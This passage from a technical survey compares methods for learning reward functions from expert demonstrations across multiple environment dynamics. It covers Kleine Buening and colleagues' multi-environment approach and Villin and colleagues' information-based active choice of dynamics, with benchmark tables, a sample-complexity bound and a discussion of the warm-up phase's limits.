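For continuous control tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the probability distribution with a collection of separately estimated rewards. Every method received 50 trajectories. The table gives average scores in ten unseen environments per task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100:

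| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments was better than using one in almost every case. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but random choice did slightly better on the other two tasks, by less than the margin of error. On Swimmer, copying the expert beat every reward-learning method, because the changes in gravity and body shape hardly affected which movements worked. The method also needs a lot of computation, since the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

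### Choosing dynamics by information

Kleine Buening and colleagues give no bound on the number of demonstrations their method needs. Villin and colleagues prove such a bound for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of dynamics, assuming that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known level of noise.

They measure the information an environment provides by how sensitive the expert's policy is to changes in the reward. Their algorithm has two phases:

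1. **Warm-up.** The learner watches the expert in each environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. **Active phase.** It repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most information about the combinations of features it knows least about.

After n rounds with m trajectories each, the learned reward's largest loss in any listed environment is of order

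d\*d_U / (nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of features that at least one listed environment can reveal, and d\* is a related quantity that accounts for noise in the demonstrations. The warm-up must take at most half the rounds, and m must not be too large. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the loss.

The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead kept visiting every environment in turn, the analysis would give a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. That bound is much worse if the list has one informative environment and hundreds of near-duplicates.

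In an environment outside the list, the loss has an additional term for feature combinations that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, just as they can't reveal a driver's attitude to tolls if none of the available regions has toll roads.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 trajectories from a list of ten very unevenly matched dynamics, then measured the largest loss across 1,000 unseen ones. The loss was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.165 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, 0.196 for visiting environments in turn, and 0.244 for a single environment. Skipping the warm-up gave the best result, 0.126. When all the listed environments revealed the same information, choosing among them made no difference.

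The gain was larger with a list of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, active choice matched with 20 trajectories the result of visiting the mazes in turn with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An entropy-regularised expert wanders uniformly in such a maze, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than another. A human who finds every goal blocked might stop or try the same wall repeatedly, and a learner that assumed entropy-regularised behaviour would draw the wrong conclusion.

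The warm-up is the weakest part of the theory. The amount of information it requires grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Its exact length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. After the warm-up, the analysis provides an ellipsoid around the estimated reward that contains the true reward with high probability. A worst-case planner could use this ellipsoid as its set of rewards, but the algorithm plans only with the estimate at the centre.
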